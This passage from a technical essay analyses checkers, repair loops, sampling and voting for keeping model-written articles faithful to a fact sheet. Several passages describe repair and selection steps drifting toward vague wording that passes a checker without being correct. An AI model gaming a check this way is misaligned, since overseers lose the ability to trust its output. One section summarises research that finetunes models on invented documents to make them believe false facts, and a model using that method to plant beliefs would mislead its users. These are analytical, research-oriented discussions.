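Some pipelines check each part before writing the next, and try again whenever the checker objects. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, worked out in October 2026 how reliable such a chain is. At each step the model produces a result and the checker accepts or rejects it. The chain keeps the first result that passes, and the whole task stops if $R$ attempts in a row fail. The chance that the chain finishes with every step correct is then at least

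$$\big[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\big]^N$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps and $\rho$ is the highest chance, at any step, that the checker rejects an attempt, so $\rho^R$ is the chance that all $R$ attempts fail. The symbol $\alpha$ is the highest chance that a result is wrong even though the checker accepted it. These rates apply when all earlier steps are correct.

Suppose the model writes the pump article in ten paragraphs with four facts each. The checker rejects one attempt in five, and 0.4 per cent of the paragraphs it accepts contain an error:

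| Attempts allowed per paragraph | Guaranteed chance of a correct article |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% |
| 2 | 63.9% |
| 3 | 88.7% |
| 5 | 95.8% |
| No limit | 96.1% |

Allowing more attempts helps a lot at first, because with only one or two the chain often stops before the article is finished. It adds little work, since a paragraph needs 1.25 attempts on average. But the guarantee never rises above $(1-\alpha)^N$, here 96.1 per cent, because each retry has to pass the same checker and the share of wrong paragraphs among those it accepts stays the same. To guarantee 99 per cent over ten paragraphs, the officer would need a writer and a checker that together keep $\alpha$ below about 0.1 per cent.

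This guarantee covers the worst case, in which nothing later corrects a wrongly accepted paragraph. A final check of the whole article could improve on it. The proof also assumes that a failed attempt has no influence on the next one, whereas most repair steps show the model the checker's objection. Seeing the objection can help the model find the error, but it can also lead the model to wording that passes the check without being correct, which raises $\alpha$.

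### Checkers vary from run to run

A checker that is itself a language model adds its own randomness. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, November 2026) examined a pipeline claim by claim to see how it failed. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared each claim with five passages from the European guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that the checker had refuted, for up to three rounds. The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times, for a total of 1,920 single-question runs.

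They reviewed all 606 claims that the checker refuted on its first pass, many of them repeats, and a physician confirmed 59 distinct errors. One run found 35.6 to 41.2 per cent of these errors, depending on the search method, and three runs together found 71 to 80 per cent. Only about 12 per cent of the errors found by the three runs appeared in all three.

This is roughly what independent runs would give. If each run independently finds 38 per cent of the errors, three runs together find $1 - 0.62^3$, or 76 per cent. Random misses are easier to deal with than systematic ones, because running the checker again will probably catch the missed errors.

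Two features of the study weaken that conclusion. The 59 errors include only those that at least one run flagged, so they leave out any error that the checker misses every time. It is also unclear whether the three runs checked the same draft. Masimov and colleagues write in one place that they produced the initial answer once per question, but imply in another that they produced one for each run. If the drafts differed, some errors may have been absent from a run because GPT-5.4 hadn't made them in that run's draft.

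Repeating the check also produces more false alarms. If the officer's checker wrongly flags 3 per cent of correct facts, and its mistakes are independent, three runs together will wrongly flag nearly 9 per cent, or three or four facts per article.

### When a repair makes things worse

The checker marked 606 claims in the cardiology study as refuted, but only 284 of them were real errors. The checker was wrong about 235, and the other 87 agreed with another source or another edition of the guidelines.

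The checker wrongly flagged 75 distinct correct claims, and rewriting turned 15 of them into errors. The correction step introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that the checker was still flagging at the end. Rewriting weakened another 36 of the 160 distinct flagged claims, some of them correct, since a vaguer statement is less likely to be flagged. In the pump article, "412 employees" could become "several hundred employees", which a checker that looks only for contradictions would pass even though the exact headcount is lost.

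These figures suggest that about one unnecessary repair in five does harm. With false alarms on 3 per cent of correct facts, such repairs would damage about 0.6 per cent of the facts in the pump article. Then 76 per cent of articles would be fully correct, compared with 82 per cent without checking. The two rates come from different tasks, both of which are harder than comparing an article with a short sheet. But a pipeline with a seemingly good checker can produce a worse article than the draft it started from.

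Masimov and colleagues report a more positive result: only 1.7 per cent of the final answers contained a genuine error. That figure counts only errors that the checker was still flagging. To look for errors the checker had missed, the physician judged 100 accepted claims without seeing its verdicts, and the results imply that 3.2 per cent of accepted claims were wrong. With about seven accepted claims per answer, roughly one answer in five would contain a missed error. Because the sample was small, the share of such answers could be anywhere from 5 to 40 per cent.

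A stronger checker would solve only part of the problem. When GPT-5.4 checked the same claims, it repeated 113 of the 235 false alarms. Its disagreements with the cheaper checker were more useful. The physician reviewed 100 accepted claims and found errors in three of the 11 that GPT-5.4 rejected, compared with two of the other 89. A person with time to read only a few claims could start with those on which two checkers disagree.

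### Can a model correct its own text?

An older objection is that a model can't reliably correct itself. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that models sometimes did worse on reasoning problems after reviewing their own answers without outside feedback. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly criticizes Chain-of-Verification because a model that checks its draft against its own knowledge may confirm a wrong answer.

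This objection is much weaker for supplied facts, because the officer's checker has the sheet as outside evidence. But evidence alone was not enough for the checker in the cardiology study, which had guideline passages, or for the models in the news corrector, which had the source article.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 recognised most of its own false claims in a new conversation after defending them in the old one. The officer should therefore run the check in a new conversation, without the reasoning that led to the draft. The factored version of Chain-of-Verification suggests separating the check further. One call could answer "Did revenue rise or fall in 2025?" from the sheet alone, and another from the article alone. A third call or a simple program would then compare the answers. Neither of the first two calls can copy the other's answer, and a question drawn from the sheet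 also reveals when the article omits a fact, because the call that reads the article cannot answer it. No study has yet tested this on a fact sheet, and it would take at least 80 short calls for 40 facts.

### Later steps inherit earlier errors

A pipeline can also pass an error from one step to the next. If the model drops the permit condition when it lists the facts, the plan and the draft will present the second plant as certain, and a final check against the list will pass an article that contradicts the original sheet. Every step should therefore receive that sheet, and the final check should compare the article with it, not with the list.

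In *When Generated Information Returns*, Yi Liu (2026) studied how errors spread when models write from earlier model output. Four models wrote short articles about twelve facts over five rounds, using material that contained both a true and a false version of each fact. From the third round, one group of writers also received the previous round's articles, while a comparison group received more outside material. By the last round, the complete false claim appeared 7.29 percentage points more often in the group that reused articles, but articles in that group endorsed it 8.33 points less often. The writers had softened the false claim by reporting it as something people said, which kept its details available to the next writer.

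A repair step could do the same. If a draft wrongly puts the opening in 1986 and the reviser changes this to "reportedly opened in 1986", the article sounds more careful but still has the wrong year.

The experiment shows less clearly how much of the error came from the earlier articles. The outside material always contained three times as many false accounts as true ones. When Liu removed the false details from the earlier articles, later writers repeated the errors nearly as often, presumably because they could still find them in the outside material. A press officer's sheet contains no competing false version, so an error in the draft should be easier to remove, provided the reviser can see the sheet.

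### A revision step that made up for a faulty prompt

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (April 2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, trained models to accept false facts, using tens of thousands of varied documents that all had to agree with one invented account of the world. Their pipeline starts with a detailed description of the invented world, called the universe context. A model extracts the key facts, and for each fact it brainstorms types of document that might mention it, such as a news report or a textbook. It then expands each type into specific ideas and writes several documents for each idea. Finally, a model criticises and rewrites every document to make it more realistic and consistent.

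Revision at first seemed to help greatly. Models trained on the revised documents accepted the invented facts much more readily than models trained on the first drafts. Wang and colleagues found that revision had removed leftover placeholders such as "[Name here]" and sentences that stated the true fact instead of the invented one.

In June 2025 they added a correction explaining that the model that wrote the first drafts had mistakenly not been given the universe context. It had only a key fact and an idea for a document to work from, so some drafts were inconsistent. Once they fixed this, revision brought only a "more modest benefit", because much of its apparent value had come from compensating for the missing context.

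They measured what the trained models believed, which is only an indirect sign of how faithful the documents were. Anyone who builds a pipeline could make the mistake, though. Suppose the officer's drafting prompt accidentally cuts off the last five lines of the sheet. A check and a revision would restore those five facts and seem indispensable, but including the whole sheet in the prompt would have done the same without the extra steps. A comparison between a pipeline and a single pass is fair only if the single pass has all the facts and clear instructions.

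### Checks by program

An ordinary program always returns the same result for the same text, so running it again won't reveal anything it missed. It can search the article for "1987", "412", "€64 million" and "€61 million", and report any that are missing. It can also list every number in the article that is not on the sheet, which would catch 1986. It can't check meaning, so "revenue rose from €61 million to €64 million" would pass, as would "412 customers". It would also report the headcount as missing if the article spelled out the number.

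In *SYNTHWORLDS*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) used such checks to produce more than 6,000 encyclopedia-style pages from lists of facts. They gave the people and places in the facts invented names, so the model that wrote the pages, GPT-5-mini, could add nothing from memory. The model also marked each name with an identification code. A program then checked that the page mentioned only entities from the list and that each name matched its code. If a page failed, the program prompted the model again.

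Two researchers later compared 28 of the pages with their lists, which held 798 facts in all. They found no contradictions, which by the rule of three puts the true rate below about 0.4 per cent. But 1.2 per cent of the facts were missing. At that rate, if omissions were independent, only 62 per cent of pages with 40 facts would be complete. The program had checked for entities that didn't belong but not for missing facts, so omissions are the errors one would expect to remain. However, the study had no comparison group without the checks, and the invented names may have done as much as the checks to prevent contradictions.

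The pump article could use a simple safeguard based on the identification codes. The model could write a marker such as HEADCOUNT wherever the number belongs, and a program could insert 412 from the sheet. The model then can't get the digits wrong, and the program can reject any draft without the marker. This works for names, dates and amounts, but not for the permit condition.

In *Grounded Optimization* (July 2026), Indukuri and Agrawal combined programs and models in five layers of defence against errors in rewritten résumés. The instructions tell the model not to invent or drop anything, and give it the release dates of technologies so that it doesn't put a 2022 tool into a job that ended in 2019. A program searches for 257 cloud-computing services and restores the original text if the rewrite mentions services from a provider the original didn't mention. Another program counts the bullet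 points and rejects a version that has lost more than one from any job. Finally, a second model reviews the result.

Indukuri and Agrawal tested it on 25 invented résumés with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, at temperature zero. Their detectors found 62 errors without any defence and three with all five layers, two of which were probably false alarms. Most of this improvement proves very little, because 55 of the 62 errors involved cloud services, and the detector that counted them ran the same code as the defence that removed them, so it could only report zero, as they point out. References to technology from the wrong period, which a different detector counted, fell from seven to one.

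### Compared with a better prompt

The résumé study also tested the written instructions alone, without the programs or the reviewer. The detectors found no errors, so one careful prompt did at least as well as the full system. Indukuri and Agrawal argue that this holds only for a capable model at a low temperature. But their tests with other models and temperatures only compared using all five layers with using none, so they didn't measure how well the instructions alone would work there.

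In the pump example, if a better prompt lowered the error rate from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent per fact, 92 per cent of articles would be fully correct. The pipeline achieves the same share with a checker that catches 80 per cent of errors and a revision that damages one fact in 1,000. It is an open question whether an instruction to go through the 40 lines before finishing would cut errors that much, but it adds almost nothing to the cost and can't damage a finished draft.

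A pipeline costs more than a single pass, but the added expense would be negligible for one article about a pump company. The cardiology pipeline cost 1.65 US cents per run, and the encyclopedia pages cost about 3 cents each. The news corrector took about a minute per summary. Measuring the checker's false alarms and the damage from repairs takes more effort, but without those figures the officer can't tell whether the extra steps are helping.

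The officer can avoid most of that damage by leaving the repairs to a person. At the rates in the pump example, the checker would flag one or two facts per article, nearly always wrongly, and a person can look each one up on the sheet in seconds. Dismissing the false alarms and correcting the real errors brings the result close to the 96 per cent of a perfect repair. Brunello and colleagues recommend a similar division of work for their logic translations. By reviewing only the items that the model flagged, annotators could bring one collection to 90 per cent accuracy after reading about a fifth of it. Without the flags, they would have had to read more than three-quarters. Over 40 per cent of that collection was wrong to begin with, so the flags were right far more often than they would be when a good model has copied a sheet almost perfectly.

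## Comparing and combining several samples

A pipeline of checks and repairs works on one draft. The press officer could instead run the same prompt several times and compare the articles. If two of them give different headcounts, at least one is wrong, so disagreement can serve as a warning. The officer could also publish whichever article scores best on a check, or merge the facts from all of them into a new article.

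### Disagreement as a warning sign

The idea of comparing samples comes from research on facts that models recall from training, where there is often no source to check against. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that if a model has learned about a subject, its samples will repeat the same facts, while invented facts will vary. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, then drew another 20 samples for each passage from the same prompt at temperature 1.

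A second model read each sentence of the original passage and answered whether each of the 20 samples supported that sentence. "Yes" counted as 0 and "no" as 1, and the sentence's score was the average. For example, a sentence that 14 samples supported scored 6/20, or 0.3. The scores, averaged over each passage, had a correlation of 0.78 with human judgments of accuracy. With only four samples, the correlation was 0.76.

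Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned disagreement into a single number. Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread. It is zero if one outcome is certain and highest if all outcomes are equally likely. Entropy over the exact wording of answers is misleading, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. The method therefore samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes the entropy over the groups:

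$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$. The full method adds up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in the group. A simpler version counts the answers instead and works about as well.

Suppose someone asks a model when the pump company opened, without giving it the sheet, and gets five answers: "1987", "In 1987", "It opened in 1987", "1986" and "The company opened in 1986". All five differ in wording, so the entropy over wordings is ln 5, or 1.61, the highest possible value for five answers. The answers have only two meanings, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the semantic entropy is 0.67. If all five had meant 1987 but still differed in wording, the semantic entropy would have been zero and the entropy over wordings would still have been 1.61.

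Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It averaged an AUROC of 0.790 for picking out wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. The method takes roughly ten times as much computing as a single answer, according to OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a plain-language account by the Oxford research group that developed it.

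The grouping step calls for judgment. In one case the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and raised a false alarm.

Whole paragraphs are harder to compare, because two samples may cover different facts without disagreeing about any. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to every question and measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim.

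Samples of a long text can also agree on something false. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) describe a biography that starts with the wrong profession and then adds an invented career to match. Several samples contained much the same story, but when the researchers asked about the profession alone, in a separate session, the answers varied.

Their method, from April 2026, therefore uses more than agreement between samples. It splits each text into claims, turns every claim into up to three questions, and has the model answer them without seeing the text. A claim becomes suspect if the answers contradict it or the claims before it, and some of that suspicion carries over to later claims. On biographies by six models, the average AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.841 for the best method that used agreement alone. On other topics it was 0.740, compared with 0.723. These gains are small, and there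 was none on GPT-4o's biographies.

### What agreement adds when there is a source

All of this research concerns facts that models recall, whereas the press officer has a fact sheet. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages that came with some of their question sets because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages. Supplying the facts evidently removes most of the errors that these methods were designed to find.

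Checking against a source also works better than checking against samples. Manakul and colleagues repeated their test with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article in place of the 20 samples. The correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.86 for their best method and from 0.74 to 0.79 for the second best, while three weaker methods barely improved or got worse. An opening paragraph covers only part of what a passage might mention, so a complete fact sheet should have a larger advantage.

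Comparing articles doesn't save any reading either. To notice that two articles give different headcounts, a checker has to find the headcount in each, and it could then just as easily check them against the sheet.

Checking for agreement also misses systematic errors. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, measured how common this is with newer models, including GPT-5.4. Among prompts that had led to a hallucination, they counted how often all the sampled responses fell into one meaning group, which makes semantic entropy zero. The share was 39 per cent for ambiguous trivia questions and 99 per cent for summaries of invented financial texts, which the researchers had filled with similar names and figures. This summary test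 is the closest to the pump article, since the prompt supplied all the facts.

The 99 per cent figure probably overstates how often the models repeated the same error. The study grouped responses by overall text similarity, and two summaries that differ in a single figure can score as almost identical. With GPT-5.4, ordinary semantic entropy did no better than guessing on the summaries (AUROC 0.492). A variant that used the exact degree of similarity instead of fixed groups reached 0.750, so the samples must have differed in some informative way. Comparing the pump articles fact by fact is therefore a better way to find disagreements among them.

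A literature-extraction study from August 2026 did compare individual answers, on a task where the prompt contained the source. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, had seven models judge whether ten research papers met each of 23 reporting criteria. Every model did this five times. The researchers then looked at the cases where two human reviewers had agreed on the answer:

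| Split among the five runs | Majority answer matched the reviewers |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 93.2% |
| 4–1 | 65.0% |
| 3–2 | 55.2% |

Even one dissenting run was a strong sign that the majority answer might be wrong, but a unanimous answer could still be wrong. Across all these cases, the majority answer from five runs matched the reviewers' judgment 89.2 per cent of the time. If the figures cover the same set of judgments, slightly more than half of the wrong majority answers were unanimous, so checking for disagreement between runs would have missed them.

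Even when the officer has the sheet, comparing samples can help catch some of the errors the checker misses. A person who sees three sentences about the second plant side by side will probably notice that only two of them mention a permit, even if the checker passed all three. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence automatically. Its method scores each candidate summary for agreement with the other samples and for agreement with the source, then picks the summary with the best weighted average of the two scores.

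Agreement can also expose mistakes in the source. In another part of their study, Romanov and colleagues had the models extract measurements from 18 papers on heart muscle and compared the results with an expert-compiled table. In several places nearly all the models disagreed with the table, and the table was wrong, once because of a faulty conversion factor. If five pump articles all differ from the sheet on the same line, the line may be ambiguous or mistaken, or the model may be repeating the same error. The officer has to decide which.

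### Choosing the best article

In best-of-$n$ sampling, a program generates $n$ texts, scores each one and keeps the highest scorer. Unlike repair, this method does not edit the chosen text, so it cannot damage correct facts. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent per fact, 82 per cent of articles are fully correct, and the chance that at least one of three is correct (pass@3) is 99.4 per cent. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that drawing more samples raises the chance that a correct one exists but does not ensure that the program selects it.

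The error rate among published articles depends heavily on which checker selects them. On a collection of labelled texts, gpt-6-sol missed 5.9 per cent of the faulty ones and flagged 28.8 per cent of the sound ones, while Perplexity Decider missed 31.5 per cent and flagged 3.2 per cent. If they did the same on the pump articles, and the officer published the first article the checker passed, 1.8 per cent of published articles would contain an error with gpt-6-sol and 6.7 per cent with Perplexity Decider. A strict checker therefore suits selection much better than automatic repair, because a false alarm in selection only uses up one more draft, whereas in repair it can turn a correct sentence into a wrong one. In about 7 per cent of cases, however, gpt-6-sol would reject all three drafts and leave the officer with nothing to publish.

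Selection can also help when most articles get a fact wrong. If 60 per cent of articles leave out the permit condition, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one of three includes it. If 90 per cent leave it out, the chance falls to 27 per cent, and the officer would need 22 articles to have a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one that includes it.

Many selectors give a score instead of a verdict, and a score that looks accurate in tests may be useless for choosing. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers to one prompt, whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector gets 0.90, while picking at random gets 0.74 on average. A judge model's scores could match human ratings well overall because it scores easy prompts higher than difficult ones, yet fail to identify the best of these four answers.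 The differences between pump articles are smaller still. An article with one wrong fact has a coverage of 39/40, or 0.975, and a single false alarm would give a perfect article the same score.

Picking the highest score favours faithful articles, but it also favours articles that benefit from a weakness in the scorer, and this problem grows with the number of samples. Suppose the scorer checks only for contradictions and occasionally raises a false alarm, so that correct articles usually score a little below the maximum. Suppose also that one article in 100 is vague, with phrases like "several hundred employees" and "a change in revenue", and gets a perfect score because it contains nothing for the scorer to flag. Three samples include such an article 3 per cent of the time, and 50 samples include one 39 per cent of the time. The officer who generates 50 articles to be safe could therefore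 publish a vague one far more often than the officer who generates three.

A scorer that checks for all 40 facts would reject that article, but the scorer will have some other weakness, so I'd keep $n$ small and have a person check the winning article against the sheet.

Choosing one article from several means accepting its errors along with its merits. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026), which deals with models that answer questions about images, notes that a single overall score suits a candidate poorly because the candidate may be partly right and partly wrong. If each fact has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, only 13 per cent of articles with 40 facts are fully correct, and even a perfect selector finds a fully correct one among three only 34 per cent of the time. Yet for nearly every fact, at least two of the three articles are right.

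### Voting and union

Merging uses this by combining the articles one fact at a time. In a majority vote, the merged list takes whichever version of a fact most articles give. The method became popular in mathematics under the name self-consistency. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025) lists a reported gain of 17.9 percentage points from it on a set of school problems. The method assumes that correct answers appear most often among the samples (*Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, 2026).

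If each of three articles gets a fact wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, and the wrong articles all give the same wrong version, the vote is wrong with probability

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

The first term covers two wrong articles out of three, and the second covers three out of three. For different error rates, this gives:

| Error rate in one article | Majority of three | Majority of five |
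|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Voting reduces errors that appear in fewer than 50 per cent of samples, and removes rare ones very effectively, but it makes errors that appear in more than 50 per cent even more common. Including more samples in the vote strengthens both effects.

The figures in the table hold only if the articles' errors are independent. If the three articles always make the same mistakes, voting leaves a 5 per cent error rate unchanged. Real errors are likely to be a mixture of shared and random ones. Suppose 1 per cent of facts are wrong in every article, and random errors account for the other 4 percentage points. A vote of three then leaves about 1.5 per cent of facts wrong, and adding more articles cannot bring that below 1 per cent.

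A union works well against omissions because it keeps every fact that appears in at least one article. If 2.5 per cent of articles omit the headcount, a union of three articles loses it about once in 64,000 times, compared with about once in 540 for a vote. If 60 per cent of articles omit a fact, the union loses it 22 per cent of the time and a vote loses it 65 per cent of the time.

But a union also collects errors. If 5 per cent of articles say that revenue rose, there is a 14 per cent chance that at least one of three does, and the merged list then contains both versions. The same goes for an invented reason for the fall in revenue. Voting suits these errors because an article that makes a false statement is usually in the minority. A sensible merger would therefore keep any fact that some article mentions, and use a vote only to decide between conflicting versions and to discard additions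 that appear in just one article. (The cardiology pipeline's three pooled checker runs were also a union, of suspected errors.)

### The merged list still has to become an article

Once the samples are merged, the officer has a list of facts but still needs an article. A model has to write it, and that generation can also leave something out.

Merging facts is pointless for the pump company because the best possible merged list is the list of 40 correct facts that the officer started with. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the facts in the merged list are wrong and the final draft gets another 0.5 per cent wrong. The four generations would then produce a fully correct article 79 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a single pass written straight from the sheet.

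Merging whole sentences instead of individual facts avoids most of the rewriting. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) scores each candidate sentence for how well it covers the source and how likely the source is to support it, and measures how much it overlaps with other candidates. For the pump articles, a method like this could take the headcount sentence from one draft and the permit sentence from another. Someone would still have to fix the transitions between them, and placing two sentences next to each other can suggest a connection that the sheet doesn't support.

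Voting and union are more useful before the writing starts, when a model has to extract facts scattered across long documents. Merging the samples then produces a list the user did not already have.

### Are the errors independent?

Extraction is also where there is good evidence about independence. For the 18 papers on heart muscle, Romanov and colleagues published the accuracy of all five runs by each model, along with the share of values that the model got right in at least three of them:

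| Model | Average of five runs | Right in at least three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 87.8% | 89.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 85.6% | 87.9% |

On average, voting raised accuracy from about 89 per cent to 91. A vote across five runs would have reached about 99 per cent if errors had been independent and equally likely for every value, but they evidently clustered on the same difficult values. Across the seven models, 76.4 per cent of values were right in all five runs, 4.4 per cent were wrong in all five, and 19.2 per cent varied.

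Kimi K2.6 gained the most from voting. One of its five runs scored 95.2 per cent and the other four about 79, while the vote scored 89.0. A user who could somehow have recognised the best run would have done better to select it.

Different models should share fewer mistakes than repeated runs of one model. Romanov and colleagues tested this with the reporting criteria. Five runs of the same model matched the reviewers 89.2 per cent of the time, barely more than one run. A vote among three different models matched them 92.1 per cent of the time, and a vote among five matched them 93.3 per cent. If five models with error rates of around 11 per cent had made independent errors, their vote would again have reached about 99 per cent, so the models shared many of their mistakes.

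The advantage of mixing models may also be smaller than it looks. Each model used a prompt it had written, so some of the gain may come from the variety of prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone reached 91.8 per cent with five runs, almost as good as the vote among three models. The reviewers agreed on only about 182 of the 230 judgments, and the gain of 4.1 points amounts to seven or eight of these. Still, a user who can do five runs has little reason to use one model for all of them if others of similar quality are available.

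### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result for voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made every move correctly using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason before answering.

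The system gave each move to a separate call. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the new position. For every move, the system kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a single sample is right with probability $p$, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the leader after a margin of $k$ votes is right with probability

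$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a margin of three, this vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error is 99.9 per cent. Without voting, it would be practically zero. The extra computation is modest, because most moves need only three votes.

The calculation again assumes that errors are independent, and Meyerson and colleagues tested this assumption. In two runs over 10,000 sampled positions, the model never made an error on the same position twice. In the full puzzle, a few positions were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Very long or badly formatted answers were a sign of confused reasoning. The system discarded them instead of repairing them, which reduced the number of positions where the first two votes were both wrong. For tasks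 where errors are more closely linked, they suggest rewording the prompt for each sample.

The success depends on each move having one correct answer, given the strategy, and being so short that a program can count identical answers. An article has neither feature. Two 900-word articles will practically never be identical, so a vote needs a model to extract the facts and decide which versions mean the same, and that model makes mistakes of its own. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost of voting grows exponentially as each call covers more steps and produces longer output, because two samples become less likely to match exactly.

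MAKER also had its plan from the start, which the researchers describe as testing execution, not insight. Someone writing an article has to decide what goes where and how to connect the facts, and each decision has several good answers. The officer could have the model vote on the parts with one right answer, such as the headcount or the founding year, but a program can copy these straight from the sheet without a vote. A second opinion would help with the permit condition and the links between sentences, but votes on those are the hardest to count.
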